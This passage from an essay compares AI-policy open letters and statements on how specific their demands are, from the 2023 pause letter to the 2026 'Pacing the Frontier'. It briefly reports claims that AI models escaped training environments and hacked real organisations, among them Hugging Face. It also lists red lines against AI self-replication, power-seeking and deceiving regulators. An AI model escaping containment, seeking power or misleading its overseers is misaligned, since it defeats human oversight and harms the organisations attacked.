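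Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A few did favour the pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe.

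People who disagreed with the request signed to slow the industry down or draw attention to it. Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up."

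The signatories' own policies varied widely. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and methods behind new models, but he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work. Rosman doubted that the public needed access to the largest models. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that would not restrict research. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. All of them wanted some significant regulation.

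These answers show that many people signed the letter without supporting the measure it named, which suggests that the public cannot reliably infer what signatories believe from specific wording. Some experts evidently sign a text when they like its general direction. This weakens the assumption, used in the earlier arithmetic on long lists, that an expert signs only if she accepts every item.

The study has limits, which Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. The sample is small and excludes people who refused to sign because of a single line, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. Most of the dated conversations took place in late April and early May, a month or more after the letter's release. By then critics had called the pause impractical, and a signatory who had hoped for one in March may have preferred to remember being realistic about its chances.

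Struckman and Kupiec nevertheless praise the Institute for making a concrete proposal, because it brought strong minds together and started hundreds of conversations. The interviews partly support them. Vardi could explain his disagreement because the letter made specific statements. If it had offered only a sentence about guardrails, he would have had to ask what that meant before he could object.

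### Managing AI Risks

In October 2023, 24 experts, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, released *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Russell told TIME that this text differed from the earlier letters because governments now understood that the risks were real. "They are asking the AI community, 'What is to be done?'" he wrote, and the experts wanted to answer. His reason implies that experts should first issue a short warning to persuade governments that a danger exists, then list measures once governments ask for them.

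The journal *Science* published a version in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. They want governments to take a number of other measures:

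- **Information:** Regulators should protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents and register key facts about frontier systems (the few most powerful ones), and monitor the use of supercomputers.
- **Audits:** Developers should give outside auditors access on site from the start of a model's development. The auditors should be able to examine the model's inner workings and train it further to see what it can do.
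- **Safety cases:** A developer should have to show, with evidence and claims that others could prove false, that its plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical device companies already do this.
- **Liability:** Developers should answer in law for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- **Emergency powers:** Governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems, limit their role in society, halt their development, and require security that can withstand hackers working for a state.

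Until such rules exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments that specify the safety measures they will take if their systems turn out to have particular dangerous capabilities.

The plan from Bengio and colleagues accommodates disagreement about the future. Its requirements would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years can support such a rule, and so can someone who expects none for thirty, since they would expect the strict requirements to stay dormant. Safety cases have the same advantage, because a developer can more easily show that a less capable system is safe. This resembles the agreement among Sunstein's judges, who decide on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. Experts can therefore name a policy without first agreeing on a forecast, and defenders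 of short statements are wrong if they think otherwise.

But the plan leaves governments to set the risk thresholds that would trigger action, even though it mentions several dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. That may be sensible, because regulators would have better tests by the time they needed them. A company could meet the plan's one firm number, the third of the budget, without changing much, by relabeling ordinary work on reliability as safety research. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) directed readers to a separate policy supplement, so the experts evidently saw a need for more detail than a short paper could hold.

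TIME observed that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Russell later described the *Science* version as a consensus paper that calls for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", according to the University of Oxford (2024). The consensus included its authors and, on TIME's account, policy researchers who worry about extreme risks, but not researchers who think such risks are remote.

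Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, had not signed the earlier letters but signed this text, even though it was longer, more detailed and more demanding. He told TIME that he preferred its cautiously optimistic tone to the alarm of the letters. When an expert declines to sign a statement, the reason may therefore be its tone rather than the number of measures it proposes.

The proposal to license future models provoked a specific argument. Some developers and commentators warned that large companies could afford a licence and small ones could not. Bengio called this "completely false", because the duty would fall only on companies that develop the largest and most capable models. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do, yet tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants open each year. Bengio's reply is better, because cafés survive regulation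 by being able to afford compliance, which is little guide to the cost of proving that a frontier model is safe. But the limit Bengio describes protects small companies only while they stay small, and one that tried to catch up with the leaders would eventually need a licence too. Critics and supporters could at least argue about who would pay, which a sentence about extinction would not have allowed.

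TIME first called the document an open letter, then issued a correction saying it was a paper. The difference matters because a co-author can be expected to have read the text and had a chance to change it, while most people who signed the pause letter saw only the final version.

### Fully drafted proposals

The Future of Life Institute became much more specific about policy in 2024. On 15 May, a group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. The Institute worried that the roadmap left the details to Senate committees, which might work them out too late. A month later, its US policy team responded with *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a set of recommendations that committees could turn into bills.

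The pause letter mentioned liability but did not say what the rules should be. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute proposed strict liability for developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems, who would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. For somewhat less capable systems, a court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. An injured person could recover the full sum from any responsible company in the supply chain, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

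The team also narrowed the "new and capable regulatory authorities" of 2023 to a single federal authority, which might start inside the Department of Energy or Commerce. Advanced models would need an independent audit and a licence before release. The team suggested applying these rules to any model that exceeded any one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ computing operations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. The rules could then still cover a model whose developer had found a way to train it with less computation. The team also named bills that Congress should pass, such as the ENFORCE Act on export controls.

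A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's site lists 134,015 signatures for the statement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from it and went further by drafting a treaty. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

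The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train freely. The upper limit is a thousandth of the figure in the invented clause earlier, and some existing models exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit.

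To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would visit the facilities, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones. States that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt their work.

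The draft also restricts some research, because its limits on computation would lose their effect if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence may not have realised that she might also have to support a ban on some computer science research.

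Scher and colleagues do not fully specify when the restrictions would end. Governments might lift them after researchers had reliably solved AI control problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence, and there were strong protections against misuse. Scher and colleagues admit that the draft would give up useful technology and America's lead in AI, and could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest beginning with smaller steps that build trust.

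Four people who did not organise the 2025 statement have cited its signatures and then described a prohibition in far more detail. Their work is a good test of Smith's step 3. A signatory who dislikes inspections or research bans has not endorsed them, but she may have to explain that to a reader who sees the two texts together.

### Can a detailed text still be a mass statement?

People who lobby for AI laws have a practical reason to prefer this amount of detail. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote model legislation that would have created a new federal office, and policymakers often asked which Cabinet department should run it. The group studied the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and talked to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. It learned that the institute was not a regulator and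 did not want to enforce AI safety rules, a problem that general discussion would probably not have uncovered. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, a solution Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

An advocate who worked with the group advises researchers who write white papers (reports that recommend a policy) to choose one proposal and defend it with numbers, named institutions and a mechanism, because politicians are too busy to compare options and fill in details. For example, a useful paper would propose that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on every H100 and A100 chip, rather than only suggest that the government could register the locations of advanced chips. A critic replied that a field should have far more ideas than drafts, since some promising ideas turn out to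 be harmful or impractical. The advocate agreed about the number of ideas but objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on proposing them as on drafting, because drafting is one of the better ways to find out which ideas fail.

Precision can also give a number more authority than it deserves. Russell has suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people. The same advocate suspects the figure comes from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with exploding musket balls. If hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement containing the figure, readers would reasonably assume somebody had checked it against modern drones.

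The four policy texts differ greatly in how many people put their names to them:

| Text | Names behind it | A precise element | Something left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause letter | 31,810 signatures | A pause of at least six months | How to measure "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| *Managing AI Risks* | 24 experts at its release | A third of AI research budgets for safety | The capability levels that trigger strict rules |
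| Recommendations to the Senate | One policy team | 10²⁵ operations as one of several thresholds | The benchmarks and the scores that would count |
| The draft treaty | Four authors | 10²⁴ operations as a legal limit | The exact conditions for lifting the ban |

The more detailed texts have fewer signatures, but detail may not be the cause. The last two were written for officials and researchers rather than the public, and their drafters did not try to collect signatures. Still, few people could honestly endorse every part of the treaty. They would need opinions on chip inspections, sanctions, research controls and relations between the United States and China, and almost nobody is an expert on all of these. Thousands might still sign if they thought the treaty was better than no treaty, which is how Rosman weighed the pause letter. Their signatures would then show support for a ban but would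 be little evidence that 10²⁴ was the right limit.

It makes more sense for a large group to sign a short text that names one policy and refers to a detailed draft by a smaller group. Organisers should publish both on the same day and collect signatures for each separately. An economist like Smith could then read the draft before deciding whether to sign the short text, and journalists could see which signatories supported only the general policy.

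## The case for one limited request

Most organisers have no detailed draft to publish beside their text. They can still ask for more than attention by requesting one outcome or one next step and leaving the design of the policy open. Signatories then know roughly what they are backing, and they don't have to pretend to know which agency should do the work or how large the fines should be. But experts may disagree most about the design that the request leaves open.

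Organisers have tried three versions of this approach since September 2025. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025) calls for governments to agree by a deadline on things that AI must never do. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released a month later, calls for a ban with conditions for lifting it. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, calls for preparing ways to control the speed of AI development in case they are needed. Measured by the six elements of specificity, each text settles about half of what a law would need, though which parts are settled differs between texts.

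| Element | *Statement on Superintelligence* | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Open | Governments | The US government |
| Action | Prohibit | Reach an international agreement | Support an international effort to develop tools |
| Object | The development of superintelligence | Uses and behaviours of AI, still to be chosen | The frontier of automated AI development |
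| Date or trigger | Open | By the end of 2026 | Open |
| Enforcement | Open | "Robust", otherwise open | Open |
| Ending or revision | When scientists agree and the public supports it | Open | Open |

### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably". The statement's short preamble mentions the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and extinction. It adds that the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

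Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the statement between the two best-known statements of 2023. Its signatories want more than the priority in the Center for AI Safety's sentence, but they don't ask anybody to stop building or using ordinary AI. Mowshowitz signed it. He didn't sign the pause letter but was glad at the time that it existed, and he now considers that reaction a mistake. Opponents have used the pause letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted to halt development in March 2023. He expects less trouble from a ban on superintelligence, because its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. By their own forecast, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

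The argument assumes that regulators could tell which projects might lead to superintelligence. One signatory doubted this on the forum LessWrong, where *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* also appeared. He wanted the prohibition to cover artificial general intelligence as well, since anyone who had an AI equal to a person could add hardware to make it think faster, or run many copies at once. Another reader replied that he would like such a statement too, but that this one had a different purpose. He thought there was probably enough agreement that building superintelligence under present conditions would be bad, but not yet enough that people should therefore stop building general AI. This is a fair account of why organisers limit a request, but it doesn't answer the technical objection. If the signatory is right, an effective ban would have to start well before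 superintelligence, and some people who signed the narrow statement would find that they had backed a much wider ban.

The conditions for lifting the ban leave at least as much undecided. To apply "broad scientific consensus", someone must decide which scientists to ask, what to ask them and what share must agree. Suppose that 80 per cent of 5,000 AI researchers think a project is safe, but only 40 per cent of the 300 who specialise in safety do. Two governments could then cite the statement for opposite decisions, one lifting the ban and the other keeping it. It is no easier to decide what "safely" means. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks that people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. How much risk to accept is again partly a question of values. Scientists would also have to judge a system that nobody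 is allowed to build, so their evidence would have to come from weaker systems.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean the support of Americans or of people everywhere, and a government could measure it with a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. The organisers' polling found that 64 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement's position, while 5 per cent supported the status quo. The ban itself has strong public buy-in only if 64 per cent is enough, and in that case a later poll with 64 per cent in favour of building superintelligence would also meet the condition, even if most of the others were firmly opposed.

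One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that no technology, from fire to the mobile phone, has ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less for ever. He exaggerates, but his complaint helps explain how the text attracts signatures. Someone who wants a permanent ban can sign because she expects the conditions never to be met, while someone who wants a five-year delay can sign because he expects them to be met by then. They agree on what to do this year, and they can sign without finding out how much they disagree about what should happen later.

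### Ball's objection and Alexander's defence

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. As Mowshowitz reports the exchange, Ball's main argument runs roughly like this:

1. Without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible.
2. A ban that works therefore requires worldwide coordination.
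3. An organisation that could stop everybody on earth would have essentially unchecked power.
4. Most people who like the sentence would not like that organisation, so any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign".

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

Suppose 900 people sign a call for a ban, but 300 of them would accept only a treaty with inspections, another 300 only a national law, and the remaining 300 only a pact among companies. All 900 signed honestly, yet 600 of them would oppose whichever of the three was proposed.

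The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people may state what they value without saying how to achieve it, because this creates common knowledge that many of them care, and they can then come up with specific plans. He also questioned whether a ban would have to take the form that Ball assumed, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. This last question is the strongest part of his reply, because to answer it Ball must compare two unpleasant outcomes instead of describing only one. Mowshowitz adds that a policy of building superintelligence as soon as possible would not feel nice to sign either.

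Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the ban to one on child labour, which people rightly demanded before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out, and Mowshowitz was not convinced that this was relevant. But a country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, and it can begin with mines and add farms later. It gains little from banning superintelligence on its own if another country builds it. The signatories are therefore also asking for worldwide coordination, whether or not they had it in mind.

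Step 3 is the weakest in Ball's argument, because coordination doesn't necessarily need an organisation with unchecked power. One critic pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mention the body that verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, without having unchecked power. But governments had less to gain from keeping nerve gas than they might expect to gain from superintelligence, so an inspectorate for AI would probably need stronger powers.

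Ball also wrote that he would have stayed silent if the text had simply said that people should never build superintelligence. He was troubled by the part about waiting until it is safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, guessed that the drafters had added the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball is wrong about how he would have reacted, and he may be, but Ball's preference makes some sense. A permanent ban can express a moral position, like the demand to abolish slavery, a comparison that Ball partly accepted, while a conditional ban needs somebody to judge when the condition is met and to decide which experiments are allowed in the meantime. Drafters tend to expect that a condition for ending the ban will win over doubtful experts, but it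 can also drive away those who think hardest about how the policy would work.

Alexander's defence answers the complaint that nobody has designed the ban yet. It is weaker against the claim that every design would be intolerable, because signatures can't show that a tolerable one exists. That requires a written design, and the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an attempt at one. Its chip inspections and research controls suggest that Ball was right about how signing it would feel, but they don't suggest that it would be worse than having no ban.

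### A deadline without a list

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves out a different part, which is what the red lines should be. It was launched in September 2025, at the start of the week when heads of state speak at the UN General Assembly. It opens by warning that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, which would increase risks such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and that people may find it harder and harder to keep meaningful control. It then urges governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to ensure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

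The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The call itself contains no red lines. The organisers' FAQ gives examples, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons or deploying a system that people cannot shut down, but says the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular line. Scientists and diplomats are to define the lines together.

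One of the organisers wrote on a discussion forum that naming even one line would probably have ended the project. The core team could not agree on wording, and he believed that some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good. They also left out the word "extinction", because it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing human control instead, which early signatories had described as more concrete for policymakers. Some of the team had hoped to finish in ten days, but even with these omissions the drafting took far longer than planned.

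A critic on the same forum replied that the result was close to empty, and suggested replacing "red lines" with "good governance" to see whether the text lost anything. He also invented three red lines, including a ban on any AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, and argued that these bad rules fitted the organisers' definition as well as the examples did. He reasoned that the organisers would surely oppose his rules, so they must have a narrower set of policies in mind than the signed text includes. He expected conflict once signatories found that they had backed very different things.

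The organiser answered that the call does rule things out. Signatories want an international agreement, not a national law, and enforced prohibitions, not just a duty to run tests. There is no obvious place to draw a line, but he pointed out that regulators in aviation and nuclear power work with a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. That limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but it matters that they chose one.

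The organiser is right that his text excludes voluntary pledges and purely national rules, which a call for "good governance" would not, but the critic is right about the lines. The call lists mass unemployment among the dangers, and Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, who both study labour markets, signed it. None of the organisers' ten examples concerns jobs, so an economist who signed because of unemployment may have supported a campaign about weapons, surveillance and loss of control.

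The deadline is also less firm than it looks. The signed text asks for an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. In their answers to questions, the organisers describe a more modest target for the same date, which is either a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments launching treaty negotiations. A government could meet this target and still be years away from the agreement in the signed text. The organisers had good reason to aim lower, since treaties usually take a long time, but a signatory who read only the call would expect much more.

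By contrast, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers from China and the West, wrote down their lines in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which they agreed in Beijing, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
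- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

The line on deception protects the other four, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit on abilities that a system can hide. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and to give companies access to world markets only if their home country met shared standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share Bengio and colleagues proposed.

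A reader of this list knows what the scientists fear and can dispute each item. But the lines are still vague, because "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" all have borderline cases. US congressman Gottheimer (2026) complained in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. An official checking whether those models had crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks would first have to decide how large a loss counts as serious. The scientists seem to have expected such problems. They called for methods to put the lines into practice before any system came close to crossing them, and they planned to extend the list at later meetings.

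The Beijing scientists were probably able to agree on a list because they belonged to one field and had met to discuss it. The call's organisers wanted signatures from former presidents, diplomats and Nobel laureates in several sciences, most of whom have no professional opinion on when self-improvement becomes dangerous. The organisers could have had both a specific list and a broad group of signatories by asking governments to take the Beijing list as a starting point for negotiation, which would have committed nobody to its wording. Instead, they cite the Beijing statement only in their answers to questions.

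The organisers have continued to work on the lines since the launch. Their example about cyberattacks was one sentence in 2025 and now covers three kinds of attack. They have also held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The workshops were probably less independent than this suggests, because all six areas appear in the call or in the examples published with it, which the participants had presumably read. But the workshops do show that somebody has taken on the task that the call left open.

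### Preparing to slow down without deciding to

*Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of the leading AI companies, makes the most cautious request of the three. It was released with more than 1,100 signatures. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, recording 867 named signatories, 267 anonymous ones and 70 public comments. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Ball.

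Their text has about half a dozen clauses, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on nearly all of them. He thought it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reprints and answers Soares's remarks, so the two disagree in unusual detail about a few dozen words.

The employees' statement begins: "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." Soares considers this a strange way to describe a field whose experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. He writes that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement about better commutes. Mowshowitz agrees that the opening sentence is the softest in the text.

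The next part gives the grounds for worry. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Soares calls this part solid. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, supports it from experience. He writes in his comment on the list that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that he is not sure what the limit is.

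The employees then write that, to realise AI's potential, society "may need the option to buy time". Soares objects to the phrase about realising AI's potential because it presents AI as a good thing that needs some extra care, whereas he sees AI as closer to an explosive. Mowshowitz finds this objection too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside". Soares also finds "may need" evasive, but he grants that such hedges are usually needed to get people to sign.

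The time would serve "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Soares's most important criticism is that readers and signatories will understand "emerging risks" differently. Readers will think of models that break out of their test environments and hack other companies, as an OpenAI model had done to the AI company Hugging Face shortly before. Signatories may mean AI systems that improve and copy themselves until they displace humanity. This makes the phrase ambiguous and not merely general. Mowshowitz writes that it is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that he thinks this was correct. Soares also doubts that security measures or oversight would do much against superintelligent machines. Mowshowitz replies that the employees present them as necessary, not sufficient.

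Soares proposes replacing the whole passage with a statement that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz prefers this wording and thinks people ought to be able to say it, particularly since it already includes "may". But he believes that many signatories would not have signed a statement containing "stop", and he supports the decision to leave the word out.

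The employees then explain that they do not slow down themselves because every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Almost all the commenters who mention competition agree but draw different conclusions. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, arguing that the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments.

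The request begins by mentioning "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares reads this as an attempt to look as if somebody has the situation under control, while Mowshowitz reads it as a way to appeal to the White House by linking the request to existing policy. The employees then ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they don't specify any tools. One candidate comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if a company reports enough information. An inspector might use this to check what a company had run on its chips.

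Soares calls "pace" a weasel word, and Mowshowitz calls it a very strong choice. The comments that akrolsmir copied show how much it covers:

| Signatory | View of pacing |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | To survive, people must coordinate to slow the race |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon want a slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Progress is not yet dangerously fast, but the option is worth having |
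| Grace Atwood, Anthropic | Slowing down means moving effort to safety research, not doing less research |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead and not slow down while rivals advance |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, so people should plan it carefully |
| Lauren Deason, Meta | The meaning of pacing needs much more clarity |

Gao and Moore would probably vote differently on most bills, but they can still sign the same request. Suppose the tools would cost 1 billion dollars to develop and would prevent 100 billion dollars of harm if the world turned out to need them. Anybody who thinks the chance of needing them is above 1 per cent should then think them worth developing. Gao's estimate is presumably far above that, and Hadfield's need only be slightly above it. People with very different forecasts can therefore support a request to prepare,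 much as economists could unite behind a request for better employment statistics.

But the sum leaves out any harm the tools might do. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who describes his endorsement as conflicted, fears that companies would capture the regulator. Tools for slowing everyone down also make a slowdown more likely. Gao considers that an advantage, but someone who thinks governments would use the tools too early would not. Dawn Song of Meta writes that building the capacity differs from deciding whether to use it, and that using it would require rigorous evidence and broad international agreement, but the signed text does not include that requirement.

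Some outsiders also failed to keep the two decisions separate. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the employees call for neither a stop nor a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described tools for slowing development if necessary, which is close to the letter's text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a framework "capable of throttling AI development", which is accurate but sounds much more forceful. Gottheimer cited his support for the employees' letter while asking for clear, mandatory rules, which the employees had not requested. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, state lawmakers used the language of pacing to ask the laboratories themselves to set up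 a framework immediately.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the text is about as good as it could have been. He places it on the "Pareto frontier" between how much a letter says and who will sign it, meaning that no other wording would have said more without losing signatures. He credits the decisions to separate preparing from acting, to write "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and not to spell out the threat to human survival. Tim Fist, another commentator, observed that the text does not describe the interventions or give lawmakers conclusive evidence of the risks. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks including them would have been a serious mistake.

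The comments give his claim some support. Moore and Sawyer are very unlikely to have signed a call to stop, and Song calls pacing "heavy-handed" even as an option held in reserve. But only about 6 per cent of the people on the copied list left a public comment, and no one seems to have tested Soares's sentence on the rest. The organisers could have asked a sample of employees to choose between the two versions.

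Even if Mowshowitz is right that *Pacing the Frontier* is on the Pareto frontier between clarity and signatures, that settles less than he suggests, because other statements could be on it too. A blunter letter might say as much as any text could while getting 400 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which does mention extinction, might also be on the frontier. Preferring *Pacing the Frontier* requires thinking that the extra signatures are worth more than the missing clarity. Soares evidently disagrees, although he is glad that the statement exists.

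### When an open design defers a disagreement and when it conceals one

Leaving a question open does no harm if everybody can see that it is open and would want the same next step whatever the answer. Hadfield and Gao disagree about whether to slow down now. The employees openly deferred that question by using the word "option", and Hadfield would have no reason to withdraw his name after reading Gao's comment.

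The phrase "emerging risks," by contrast, could be misread. An official might read the letter, conclude that the employees are worried about break-ins, and fund better security at the laboratories. If Soares is right about what many signatories meant, the official would have misunderstood them and could not have known it from the text. Mowshowitz accepts the ambiguity because he thinks the case for preparing is strong enough on either reading. That may be true of the first steps, but it will stop being true when officials have to decide how much to spend, or whether a tool must be able to stop AI development altogether. They may then feel misled.

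Organisers can tell which kind of disagreement they have by asking each signatory, before publication, which designs they would refuse. If at least one workable design is acceptable to all the signatories, or nearly all, they have only deferred their disagreement and can choose a design later. If no design is, the shared wording conceals the disagreement. A request for research on how to verify what companies do with their chips would probably pass this test. A ban on superintelligence is less certain to pass. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, a nationalist who worked for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the two may well disagree about an international inspectorate. Ball's objection amounts to a prediction that the ban would fail the test.

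Someone also has to take up a deferred question. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, mentions the ozone treaty as a model, and in that case governments returned two years later to write the rules. The Beijing scientists planned to extend their list at later dialogues, and the organisers of the Red Lines call hold workshops on theirs. The employees have asked Washington to support the work on pacing. The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't ask anyone to do anything in particular, so its signatories have nobody to follow up with.

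## The case for waiting, and whether named policies go out of date

The drafters discussed so far all want somebody to act soon, but they disagree about how specifically to say what should be done. Some economists think any call to act is premature, however it is worded, because nobody yet knows enough about AI's effects to decide which direction it should take.

### Steering before anyone knows the effects

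John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked *We Must Act Now* on the day it appeared. According to Axios, he complained on X that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He gave the full argument in a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He doesn't doubt the technology, and hopes that it will define our age as the steam engine defined the 1830s. His argument runs roughly like this:

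1. Nobody can predict what a completely new technology will do, and economists are especially bad at it.
2. People who want to regulate should first document a market failure (a case where free exchange leaves people worse off than they could be). They should then show that a regulation would fix it, and consider how the regulation itself might fail. The signatories have done none of this.
3. Governments that steer a technology usually slow it down to protect somebody, as when they shield taxi firms from Uber or Uber drivers from driverless cars.
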